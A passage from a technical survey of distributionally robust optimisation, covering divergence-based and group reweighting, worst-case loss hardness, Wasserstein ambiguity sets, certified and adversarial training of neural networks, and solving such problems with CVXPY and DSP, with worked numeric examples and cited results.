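For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ log((1/n) Σ_i e^(ℓ_i/λ)), and substituting this back leaves the logarithm of an average exponential. The adversary's weights are proportional to e^(ℓ_i/λ), so every point keeps some weight as long as λ is positive. For two points with losses 1 and 3 and a radius of 1/8, the best λ is about 1.87, the weights are about 0.26 and 0.74, and the robust loss is 2.49, compared with an average loss of 2.

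Capping each weight at 1/(αn) gives conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, because the adversary puts as much weight on the largest losses as the cap allows. The radius has no effect because φ is either zero or infinite. With losses of 1, 2, …, 10 and α = 0.2, the robust loss is the average of 9 and 10. The dual gives the same value at η = 8, since 8 + (1 + 2)/2 = 9.5. The optimal η is a threshold that separates the losses that receive weight from those that don't.

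### The χ² case and the variance

With φ(t) = ½(t − 1)², the robust loss has a closed form for small radii. Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, derive it in a few lines. Let ℓ̄ be the average loss, s² the variance of the losses, and u_i = p_i − 1/n the change in weight. The changes add up to zero, and the divergence limit becomes Σ_i u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n. Then

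Σ_i p_iℓ_i = ℓ̄ + Σ_i u_i(ℓ_i − ℓ̄) ≤ ℓ̄ + √(2ρ/n) √(ns²) = ℓ̄ + √(2ρs²),

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Equality holds when the u_i are proportional to ℓ_i − ℓ̄, so the adversary adds weight to each point in proportion to how far its loss lies above the average.

For losses of 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. A radius of 1/8 gives weights of 1/4 and 3/4 and a robust loss of 2 + √(2/8) = 2.5. The original dual gives the same value at λ = 2 and η = 2, where its three terms are 0.25, 2 and 0.25.

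The formula stops working when the best u_i would make a weight negative. It holds as long as

√(2ρ)(ℓ̄ − smallest loss) ≤ s.

In the example, this requires a radius of at most 1/2, at which the weights are 0 and 1 and the robust loss is 3. At ρ = 2 the formula gives 4, which is more than either loss. With more points, the failure can be harder to notice. For losses of 1, 2 and 6 and a radius of 0.75, the formula gives 5.65, with a weight of about −0.04 on the first point. In the true worst case, that weight is zero and the robust loss is 5.63. The dual in the table handles both cases because its max(0, ·) drops the points whose weight has reached zero.

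Namkoong and Duchi use this result to penalise variance. The average training loss differs from the expected loss on new data by an amount roughly proportional to √(s²/n). If the radius is r/n for a constant r, the χ² penalty √(2rs²/n) is proportional to the same quantity. Minimising the robust loss therefore favours models whose average loss is both low and reliably estimated.

Adding the penalty directly to the mean loss can make the objective non-convex. For example, if two points have losses |θ − 1| and |θ + 1| and ρ = 2, the penalised mean rises with slope 2 from θ = 0 to θ = 1 and with slope 1 after that, so it is not convex. The robust loss is 1 + |θ|, which is convex. Namkoong and Duchi show that, for losses in an interval of length M, the robust loss is never above the penalised mean and at most 2Mr/n below it.

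One test of the method was predicting where an HIV enzyme cuts a protein, using 6,590 examples, about a fifth of them positive. At the largest radius, the test error on the rare positive class fell from 18.8% to 14.7%, while the error on the common class rose from 3.2% to 3.3%. The test logistic loss rose from 0.17 to 0.30, although overall accuracy improved. In a collection of 804,414 news documents, recall (the share of a category's documents that the model finds) rose from 67.6% to 76.8% for the rarest of four categories. Precision (the share of flagged documents that belong to the category) fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. A radius ten times larger raised recall only to 79.7% and cut precision to 74.8%. In the HIV test, r/n was about 1.7, far too large for the theorem that guarantees equality with the variance penalty to apply. The results therefore support reweighting more than the variance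 explanation.

### Small batches understate the worst case

Large models train on small random batches of data, and an adversary who can reweight only the points in one batch is weaker than one who can reweight the whole dataset. In the earlier example, with losses 1 and 3 and a χ² radius of 1/8, the robust loss on the full data is 2.5. If we draw batches of two with replacement, a quarter of them contain two losses of 1, a quarter contain two losses of 3, and half contain one of each. The average robust loss over these batches is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25. With batches of one, the adversary has nothing to reweight, so the average is the ordinary loss of 2.

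In the dual, the bias comes from minimising over λ and η separately for each batch, because the average of the separate minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average. If all batches share the same variables λ and η, the dual objective is an ordinary average over data points, and any batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. This works well for conditional value at risk, where only η remains. For the χ² limit, dividing by λ makes the gradients unstable when λ is small. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) cites a report that the method fails to converge in practice.

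Levy and colleagues therefore analyse the biased version. For batches of m points and losses between 0 and B, they bound the bias by a constant times B/√(αm) for conditional value at risk and B√((1 + ρ)(log m)/m) for the χ² limit. If the χ² divergence enters as a penalty instead of a limit, the bound shrinks as 1/m. A small α is difficult because few batches contain the worst losses. With α = 0.01, about nine in ten batches of ten points contain none of the worst 1%.

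Their experiments trained linear classifiers on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bias was already negligible with batches of about ten, and the batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use all the data at every step. They tried an estimator that avoids almost all the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but its gradients were so noisy that a well-tuned biased method did better.

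### Reweighting whole groups

A divergence ball contains many mixtures that will never occur, such as one that gives extra weight only to mislabelled examples. An analyst who knows which shifts are plausible can sort the data into groups and let the adversary reweight the groups, with equal weights for the examples within each group. This is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The worst mixture puts all the weight on one group, so training minimises the largest of the groups' average losses.

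In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on three datasets where a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most water birds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, few blond people are men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group of the test data.

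| Dataset | ERM, trained to convergence | Group DRO, trained to convergence | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When trained to convergence, the networks classify almost every training example correctly, including those in the rare groups. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero under both ERM and group DRO, so the adversary can barely raise the loss by reweighting the groups. With early stopping or a much stronger penalty on the parameters, the network can no longer fit every example, and fitting some groups better means fitting others worse. ERM then fits the rare groups poorly, while group DRO keeps their loss lower.

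Comparing the two early-stopped columns exaggerates the benefit, because early stopping hurts ERM on two of the datasets. Group DRO with early stopping still gains 26, 47 and 12 percentage points compared with the better ERM column. Its average accuracy is 1 to 4 points below that of fully trained ERM. It also needs a group label for every training example, and many datasets lack these labels.

### Models that fit every training point

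Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove the failure at convergence in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. When a linear model is trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, the gradient of each point's loss is a multiple of x_i. θ therefore moves only along linear combinations of the x_i, whatever the weights are and however they change during training. If the model has more features than data points and the x_i are linearly independent, exactly one θ reachable from the starting point fits all the targets. The weights affect the path θ takes and how fast it moves, but in the earlier example with data points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 3 and 4, training from zero never changes the third coefficient, so it can only end at (3, 4, 0).

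Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. A mild penalty on the parameters doesn't help, because if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from ERM's by order √ε. This agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where regularisation helped only when it was strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

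When a linear model is trained with the logistic loss, its parameters grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest minimum margin. Giving a point a weight of 5 is like including it five times, so it leaves every margin unchanged.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) already answered earlier versions of this objection in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. They attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. For a large margin z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z), so multiplying it by a weight w is equivalent to reducing the margin by log w. This fixed reduction stops mattering as the margins grow. If the loss instead falls as 1/z^a, the same weight effectively divides the margin by w^(1/a), which matters however large the margins become. Training with such a loss produces a classifier that depends on the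 weights.

In their tests, networks that kept training with the new loss after fitting the training data perfectly were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the reweighted logistic-type loss. One test used ten times as many cats as dogs for training and equal numbers for testing, and the other used a small sample of CelebA. Combined with group DRO on CelebA, the new loss gave a worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than the best competing loss did. On the cats and dogs, one competing loss was 2 points better than the new loss after extensive tuning.

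This reply applies only to classification. In linear regression, the gradient of any loss of the residual is a multiple of x_i, so changing the loss cannot make the weights affect the solution if training still fits every target. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume linear or very wide models and long training. They add that benchmark studies found little benefit from reweighting on realistic data even with early stopping, so the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA may not be typical.

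### Training language models

The perfect-fit objection is weaker in reinforcement learning for language models, because many training problems remain unsolved. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 14,100 mathematics problems. Their baseline, GRPO, weights all problems equally. It has the model attempt each problem four times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem.

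The robust version has no fixed groups. It tracks how often the model gets a problem right at least once in eight attempts, sorts the problems into bins by this rate, and moves them between bins as the model improves. Each bin's weight is the exponential of a running average of its loss, so bins with higher losses have more influence on the update. For B bins with average losses L_b, such weights correspond to minimising

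λ log Σ_b e^(L_b/λ),

which is at least the largest L_b and exceeds it by at most λ log B. Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler dual with λ held fixed.

A second method redistributes the attempts, keeping an average of four per problem, and leaves the weights unchanged. The analysis suggests making the number of attempts proportional to the square root of the gradient's variance, so a bin with four times the variance gets twice the attempts. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

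| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Redistributed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Reweighting gains 5 to 7 points, but these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run and measure overall performance, not performance on the hardest group. The method also leaves its weights unnormalised, which changes the effective step size, so part of the gain could come from the step size. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weights. The standard form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the new one kept weight on about 24.

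## When does exact dualisation fail?

Exact dualisation can fail when the adversary's objective is not concave in the uncertain data and also does not reduce to a function of a single number per data point. Without concavity, the dual value may exceed the true worst case, and finding the worst case by comparing the two ends of an interval requires the reduction to one number. A linear predictor with a separate uncertainty set for each point has this reduction, because each loss depends on x only through x·θ. The reduction is not available in general when several losses share the same uncertain values, when the model has several outputs, or when the prediction is not linear in the data.

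### Why maximising a convex function is hard

Linear and convex functions both reach their maximum over a polytope at a vertex. A solver can maximise a linear function by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring vertex, because a vertex with no better neighbour is a global maximum. A convex function can have many local maxima that are not global. To be sure of the maximum, a solver may have to check a large share of the vertices, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension.

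Computing the worst-case loss can be hard even in a simple regression problem. Take n data points with one feature each, θ = 1 and targets of zero, so the total squared loss is Σ_i u_i², where u_i is the uncertain value of the feature for point i. Each u_i lies between −1 and 1, and together they must satisfy Σ_i a_i u_i = 0 for given positive integers a_i. The loss reaches n only if every u_i is 1 or −1, which requires splitting the a_i into two groups with equal sums. This is possible for 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 = 8, so the worst-case loss is 3. It is impossible for 3, 5 and 7, where the worst-case loss is 2.64, at u = (1, 0.8, −1). For these numbers, an uphill search can also stop at (−1, 1, −2/7), where the loss is only 2.08.

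Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method for finding the worst case in every problem of this form would therefore solve the partition problem. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, and many practical ones are easier. Vidal and Ferry report that integer programming solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

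### One error in several data points

Suppose a meter gives the exact total for two days, but the division between the days is uncertain. An error u that raises the first day's reading lowers the second day's by the same amount. If both residuals are 1 at the recorded values and the coefficient is 1, the total absolute loss is

|1 + u| + |1 − u|, with u between −1 and 1.

The sum of the two terms equals 2 for every allowed u, so the worst case is 2. Bounding each term separately gives 2 + 2 = 4, which is a valid upper bound but twice the true value.

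The overstatement can also change the fitted model. With a coefficient of θ and the same recorded residuals, the true worst case is the larger of 2 and 2|θ|, while the separate treatment gives 2 + 2|θ|. The separate treatment therefore penalises every non-zero coefficient, although coefficients between −1 and 1 do not increase the true worst case.

A problem can still be easy to solve exactly when data points share an error. If one number u enters the losses of 1,000 data points, the total loss is still convex in u, so its maximum is at one end of u's interval. The analyst can require the total losses at both ends to stay below a common bound. With k shared errors in a box, this method needs 2^k totals. Gorissen and den Hertog describe another exact method, which enumerates the linear pieces of the losses. For n absolute losses there are 2^n combinations of signs, and the adversary's problem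 is linear for each combination. The first method is practical only for a few shared errors and the second only for a few data points, so neither is practical with 30 shared errors and 1,000 data points.

The enumeration is unnecessary when each error enters only one absolute loss and the set still contains every error vector after any of its signs are flipped. The adversary can then choose the sign of each error so that it increases the loss. For example, the errors in |1 + u₁| + |1 − u₂| share the budget u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, but their signs can be chosen independently, so the worst case is 2 + √2, or about 3.41.

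When no exact method is practical, the analyst can improve the separate bound by letting it depend on the error. In the meter example, the separate treatment bounds each term by the constant 2. The linear functions 1 + u and 1 − u also bound their respective terms for every allowed u, but their sum is always 2, so using them removes the overstatement. In general, the solver optimises the coefficients of these linear functions together with θ, and ordinary duality eliminates the remaining "for every u" condition. The resulting bound is never worse than the one from constants, though it may still exceed the true worst case. Quadratic functions can give a tighter bound still, but they require semidefinite constraints.

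After training, the analyst can still look for the true worst case at the chosen θ. Gorissen and den Hertog formulate this as a mixed-integer program in which binary variables select the active piece of each loss. With θ fixed, this is one hard maximisation, which may be practical to solve even when the exact training problem is not.

### Several outputs

A model that predicts 24 hourly electricity prices from one set of features has 24 residuals that all depend on the same uncertain x. Whether the worst case is tractable depends on the loss. If the loss is the largest absolute error over the day, each absolute error can be maximised separately, which takes 48 support functions, two for each hour. If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, each of the 2^24 (almost 17 million) combinations of signs gives a different linear function of x.

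Classification with several classes has the same difficulty. Let m_j be the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the score of class j. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, equals log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)). With linear scores, it is easy to minimise each m_j separately, and inserting these minima into the formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With two classes there is only one m_j, so the bound is exact. With more classes, the minima may occur at different x, so there may be no x that attains the bound.

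### Structured errors in least squares

Bertsimas and Copenhaver derive exact penalties for uncertainty sets that let the adversary change the residuals in any direction. The structure of many data matrices restricts these changes. In a time series, for example, each reading appears in several rows, as yesterday's value in one and as the value from two days ago in the next, so an error in it affects several predictions.

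Suppose a model predicts a quantity by x₂ − x₁ on one day and x₃ − x₂ on the next, and both residuals are 1. Each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. The worst-case total squared loss is 5, with one residual at 2 and the other at 1. Treating the rows separately gives 8 because it allows both residuals to reach 2, which would require the same reading, x₂, to be too high in the first row and too low in the second.

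When many readings lie in a box, finding the true value is one of the NP-hard quadratic problems that Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos studied. A single Euclidean limit on the whole vector of errors makes the problem tractable. The objective is still convex, but by the S-lemma, maximising a quadratic subject to one quadratic constraint has an exact dual under Slater's condition. El Ghaoui and Lebret used a semidefinite program of this kind for data matrices with a known structure. Concavity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for exact dualisation.

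### Two Wasserstein balls

An analyst may have a second dataset that resembles the first, such as synthetic records or data from another region. Selvi and colleagues use such data to shrink the ambiguity set in logistic regression. They assume that the true distribution lies within a type-1 Wasserstein distance ε of the training data and within ε̂ of the auxiliary data, so the adversary must choose a distribution in both balls. This leaves fewer distributions to guard against but makes the problem much harder to solve.

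With one ball, the dual asks how far the adversary should move training point x_i at a price of λ per unit of distance. With two balls, it pairs each training point x_i with each auxiliary point x̂_j and asks for the largest value of

f(x·θ) − λ‖x − x_i‖ − λ̂‖x − x̂_j‖,

where f is the logistic loss and both labels are +1. The distances are measured from different centres, so staying at x_i is no longer free. The worst x may be at neither point. As with features restricted to a known range, piecewise linear losses such as the hinge loss have an exact dual, but the logistic loss does not fit that form. Selvi and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even with one point in each dataset.

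They replace it with a convex problem that gives an upper bound. As for an intersection of uncertainty sets, the idea is to split θ into v and θ − v. For every x,

x·θ = x_i·θ + v·(x̂_j − x_i) + (θ − v)·(x − x_i) + v·(x − x̂_j).

If ‖θ − v‖_* ≤ λ and ‖v‖_* ≤ λ̂, the last two terms can lower the margin by at most λ‖x − x_i‖ + λ̂‖x − x̂_j‖. The logistic loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so the adversary's value is at most

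f(x_i·θ + v·(x̂_j − x_i)).

This is a convex function of θ and v. Its weakness is that it uses one v for the whole logistic curve, whereas an exact dual would allow a different split for each slope. Setting v to zero ignores the auxiliary data and recovers the single-ball problem, so the relaxed problem is never more pessimistic than that one.

Each pair of a training point and an auxiliary point needs two vectors v, one for each label. One of the paper's simulations has 100 training points, 200 auxiliary points and 100 features, which adds four million variables.

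Their main experiments used ten standard classification datasets and a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. A generator fitted to held-back records produced the auxiliary data for the ten datasets, while the auxiliary digits came from a different group of writers. The table shows test error in percent. The first column averages over the ten datasets under Euclidean attacks of size 0.05. The last column uses a Euclidean attack of size about 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

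| Training method | Ten datasets, attacked | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 23.2 | 1.55 | 99.93 |
| Robust to attacks | 21.7 | 1.55 | 3.36 |
| Robust to attacks, datasets mixed | 19.3 | 1.19 | 2.54 |
| Robust to attacks, one Wasserstein ball | 17.8 | 0.64 | 2.40 |
| Robust to attacks, two balls (relaxed) | 16.3 | 0.53 | 2.12 |

The relaxed two-ball method had the lowest error on every dataset. Most of the improvement over plain attack-robust training came from the first ball, which has an exact and much smaller formulation. The second ball reduced the error by another 1.5 percentage points on average. The experiments assumed that the analyst knows the attack's strength, and they do not show how much the relaxation loses compared with the exact problem.

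### Lower and upper bounds for neural networks

A neural network alternates linear maps with simple non-linear functions, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). Its loss is generally neither convex nor concave in the input, and finding the worst input in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes two opposite ways to approximate the worst case.

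One way to bound a network's worst-case loss is to search for an allowed input with high loss. Projected gradient descent repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, then projects it back into the allowed set. Training on the inputs it finds is called adversarial training. The loss at any such input is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a failed search does not prove that the network is robust, and a stronger attack may succeed. The second way is to compute an upper bound from a relaxation or a dual. If this bound shows that no allowed input can change the predicted class, the network is certified robust at that data point.

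Interval bound propagation is the upper bound that takes the least computation. It starts with an interval for each input and propagates the intervals through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer Wz + b, the centres μ of the intervals become Wμ + b and their half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval.

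The meter example shows what gets lost. Consider a network with one input u between −1 and 1 and the output

max(0, 1 + u) + max(0, 1 − u).

Both hidden values range from 0 to 2, so interval propagation gives an output between 0 and 4. The true output is always 2. The interval is too wide because the method ignores that both values depend on the same u. If the output is the score of a wrong class and the correct class always scores 3, no attack can succeed, but the upper bound of 4 fails to certify this.

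Tighter relaxations preserve such links. Here the hidden values, 1 + u and 1 − u, are both linear in u over the whole interval, and their sum is exactly 2. Linear bounds are not exact when a ReLU's input can have either sign. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts the interval method's box with the tighter convex hull for this case. For inputs from −1 to 1, the hull is a triangle that limits the output to (input + 1)/2, while the box allows any output up to 1.

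Exact verifiers combine such bounds with branch and bound. They split the problem according to whether a ReLU is on or off, bound each part, and discard the parts that cannot contain a successful attack. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest that compares these tools on common hardware. Kaulen and colleagues note that difficult cases often cannot be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

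### Certified and adversarial training in 2026

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It usually inserts the lower bounds on the score differences into the cross-entropy formula, as in the linear case above. One might expect the tightest relaxation to work best, but loose interval bounds train better networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother training objective they produce. The best recent methods mix the two kinds of bound, for example by minimising

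α × (upper bound) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked input).

When α is below 1, the mixture may lie below the true worst case, so a separate verifier has to certify the network after training.

De Palma improves such a method by also training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The table compares the two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The radius is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

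| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

The certified column covers only the first 500 test images. Its value of 0.0 means that the verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could not prove any of them safe, though an attack may not exist for every image. The true robust accuracy of that network could be anywhere from near zero to about 42%. For the certified network, the two bounds are almost equal, but its clean accuracy is 23 percentage points lower.

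Adversarial training alone reaches much higher accuracies under attack with other networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27–64% under AutoAttack at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 82–94%. A stronger attack could lower the AutoAttack figures, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy and not directly comparable with certified figures.

Progress in certified training has also been slower than published results suggested. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main methods with an automated search over the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They found that many older methods had been poorly tuned and that recent gains were smaller than they had appeared, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

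### Putting a price on perturbations

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get an upper bound by changing the adversary's problem. Instead of fixing a Wasserstein radius, they fix the price λ of moving the data. For each data point x̄, the adversary maximises

ℓ(x) − λ‖x − x̄‖₂²,

where ℓ is the network's loss. Suppose ℓ is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The penalty bends downwards with curvature 2λ, and ℓ bends upwards with curvature at most L. If 2λ is greater than L, the difference is strongly concave, and simple gradient steps find its global maximum even though ℓ is not concave. For a linear model with squared loss and Euclidean distance, this is the condition λ > ‖θ‖₂² that appeared in the type-2 dual.

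In each training iteration, the adversary moves a sampled data point by about 15 steps of gradient ascent, and the analyst then updates θ using the moved point. This takes 5–10 times as long as ordinary training. The network is still non-convex in θ, so training is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised objective is zero.

The analyst no longer chooses the radius but can calculate it afterwards from the distances moved. For any other radius ε, weak duality gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, equal to the average penalised loss plus λε². In the earlier regression example with residuals 1 and 7 and ‖θ‖₂ = 1, setting λ = 11 gives a radius of 0.5, where the bound equals the true worst case of 30.25. At a radius of 1, the same λ gives a bound of 38.5, while the true worst case is 36.

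The method works only when the penalty on perturbations is high, which limits it to small perturbations. It also excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth activation functions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the adversary's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Their network matched or beat other adversarial training methods against imperceptible attacks, with at least 99% accuracy on clean images. It did worse against large attacks, where the penalty is too low for concavity and the method becomes another search for high-loss inputs. For new data, the guarantee needs an extra statistical term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use.

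Later methods keep the penalty but try to improve the search for the worst case. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add random noise to the adversary's steps. With zero noise, their method reduces to that of Sinha and colleagues. One version also reallocates samples towards promising regions, which helps the search leave a local maximum. Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, train a second network to move any input to its worst-case position in one pass. Their convergence proof covers non-convex losses, but it assumes that each step nearly solves the adversary's problem, and it guarantees only a stationary point.

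### Convex training of two-layer networks

Training a neural network is still non-convex in its parameters, even with an exact upper bound on the adversary's maximum. For networks with one hidden layer, however, the whole min-max problem can be made convex.

On a fixed dataset, a ReLU neuron is on for some data points and off for the rest, and only finitely many such patterns exist. With the pattern fixed, the neuron's output is linear in its weights. Training then becomes a convex problem with separate weights for each pattern, although the number of patterns can be very large. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) extends this to adversarial training with the hinge and squared losses. The extension requires each pattern to hold throughout the uncertainty sets, so that the network is linear in x within each set and the dual-norm formulas for linear predictors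 apply. This excludes networks whose neurons switch on or off inside a set, so the convex problem can overstate the lowest achievable robust loss.

*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) proves that, for polynomial activations, there is no such gap between the optimal values of the convex and original problems. With an activation of degree two, the network's output is a quadratic function of x, so the S-lemma gives an exact dual for its worst value over a Euclidean ball. The resulting semidefinite program is practical only for small problems. For deep image classifiers, the paper instead uses its convex programs to retrain only the last two layers, and reports large gains in accuracy under attack.

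## How are the reformulated problems written and solved?

When each data point has its own convex uncertainty set and the predictor is linear, software can derive the dual. The analyst still has to describe the sets correctly and, for a large problem, choose a method that finishes in a reasonable time.

### From a list of constraints to a support function

CVXPY is a Python package for convex optimisation. The user writes the variables, objective and constraints much as they would on paper, and CVXPY converts them to conic form and passes them to a solver. Its function SuppFunc takes a list of constraints that describes a set and returns the set's support function, so the user does not have to derive the dual.

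The robust least-squares program that Luxenberg and colleagues give has about 20 lines. It first creates the variables θ, with d entries, and z, with n entries, and an empty list of constraints. A loop then does the following for each data point:

1. Create a vector x with d entries to stand for the unknown data point.
2. List the constraints on x that define X_i.
3. Call SuppFunc with x and this list, once at θ and once at −θ.
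4. Add the constraints S_{X_i}(θ) − y_i ≤ z_i and S_{X_i}(−θ) + y_i ≤ z_i.

The last three lines set the objective to Σ_i z_i², combine it with the constraints and call the solver. Only step 2 changes between applications. For a London flat, the list would contain the limits of the square, the limit on the distance from the centre, and equations that fix the seven known features. SuppFunc replaces the vector x with multipliers, so x does not appear in the problem that reaches the solver.

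If the sets differ only in their centres, it is better to call SuppFunc outside the loop, on the common set of displacements, so that all the data points share the same multipliers.

CVXPY accepts a set only if its constraints follow the rules of disciplined convex programming. These rules require every expression to be built from functions of known curvature, combined in ways that preserve convexity. They are sufficient for convexity but not necessary. For example, the function √(1 + x²) is convex, but CVXPY rejects it in that form and accepts it only when it is rewritten in a form that follows the rules, such as the Euclidean length of the vector (1, x).

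These rules do not detect every mistake. Suppose a typing error gives a feature a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 1. The uncertainty set is then empty, and the dual bound on xθ is θ − μ, where μ can be arbitrarily large. Both constraints in step 4 therefore have no effect, z_i falls to zero, and the data point drops out of the fit without an error message. Checking that each uncertainty set contains its recorded point, or some other known point, avoids this problem.

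The rules also cannot detect a loss declared in the wrong class, as in the hotel example, but a check after training can. The two support functions at the fitted θ give the ends of the residual interval, L and H. The larger of f(L) and f(H) should equal the worst-case loss the program reports for that point.

### Disciplined saddle programming

SuppFunc handles an adversary whose objective is linear. *Disciplined Saddle Programming* (Schiele, Luxenberg and Boyd, 2024) automates the dual for saddle functions, which are convex in the analyst's variables and concave in the adversary's. The accompanying Python package, DSP, works on top of CVXPY. It is well suited to the worst-case loss under reweighting because, if the adversary chooses weights p from a convex set P, the weighted loss Σ_i p_iℓ_i(θ) is convex in θ and linear in p.

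DSP reduces such problems to support functions as well. Let g_i be an upper bound on the loss of point i. Since the weights are non-negative, raising a bound can never lower the weighted sum, so

max over p in P of Σ_i p_iℓ_i(θ) = min over g of S_P(g), subject to ℓ_i(θ) ≤ g_i for every i.

The software can now dualise S_P(g) as before. For other saddle functions, it uses a conic representation, in which the function is a minimum of expressions linear in the adversary's variables. Anatoli Juditsky and Arkadi Nemirovski developed the theory behind this step.

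DSP checks that an expression is convex in one group of variables and concave in the other. No variable may belong to both groups, and no constraint may include variables from both. When a worst case appears inside a larger problem, the user must declare the adversary's variables as local, so that they cannot appear anywhere else. As in CVXPY, whether an expression is accepted depends on how it is written. DSP rejects xᵀCy written with ordinary multiplication but accepts it as an inner product of x and Cy.

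These checks would reject the original robust ERM objective because it is convex in x, so the user still has to reduce the problem to the residual interval first. For robust least squares, DSP is therefore about as convenient as SuppFunc.

DSP checks numerically whether the minimum and maximum can be swapped, so users do not have to verify this themselves. The swap is valid if the adversary's set is closed and bounded, but users may not know this condition or may want an unbounded set. DSP solves a saddle-point problem twice, dualising the maximum to get an upper bound on the value and the minimum to get a lower bound. It reports a solution only if the two bounds agree to within a numerical tolerance. If the worst case is part of a larger problem, DSP cannot make this comparison. The θ it returns still satisfies the constraints, but the value it returns may be too high, though not too low.

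Schiele and colleagues demonstrate the package on passenger records from the Titanic. They train a linear classifier with the hinge loss to predict survival, using only the 50 passengers who boarded at Queenstown. Of these, 26% survived, compared with 40.8% in the whole dataset. The adversary may give the survivors any total weight within 5 percentage points of 40.8%, with equal weights inside each class. On the 996 passengers from other ports, the robust classifier was 78.6% accurate, compared with 76.0% for the non-robust one, a difference of about 26 correct predictions. The comparison favours the robust model because the overall survival rate comes mostly from the test passengers.

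This example can be solved without DSP. The adversary chooses only the survivors' total weight, so the worst case is at one end of that weight's range, and the analyst could take the larger of two weighted losses. DSP is more useful when the weights can vary in more ways, for instance when they are limited only by their Wasserstein distance from equal weights.

### Can language models derive the reformulation?

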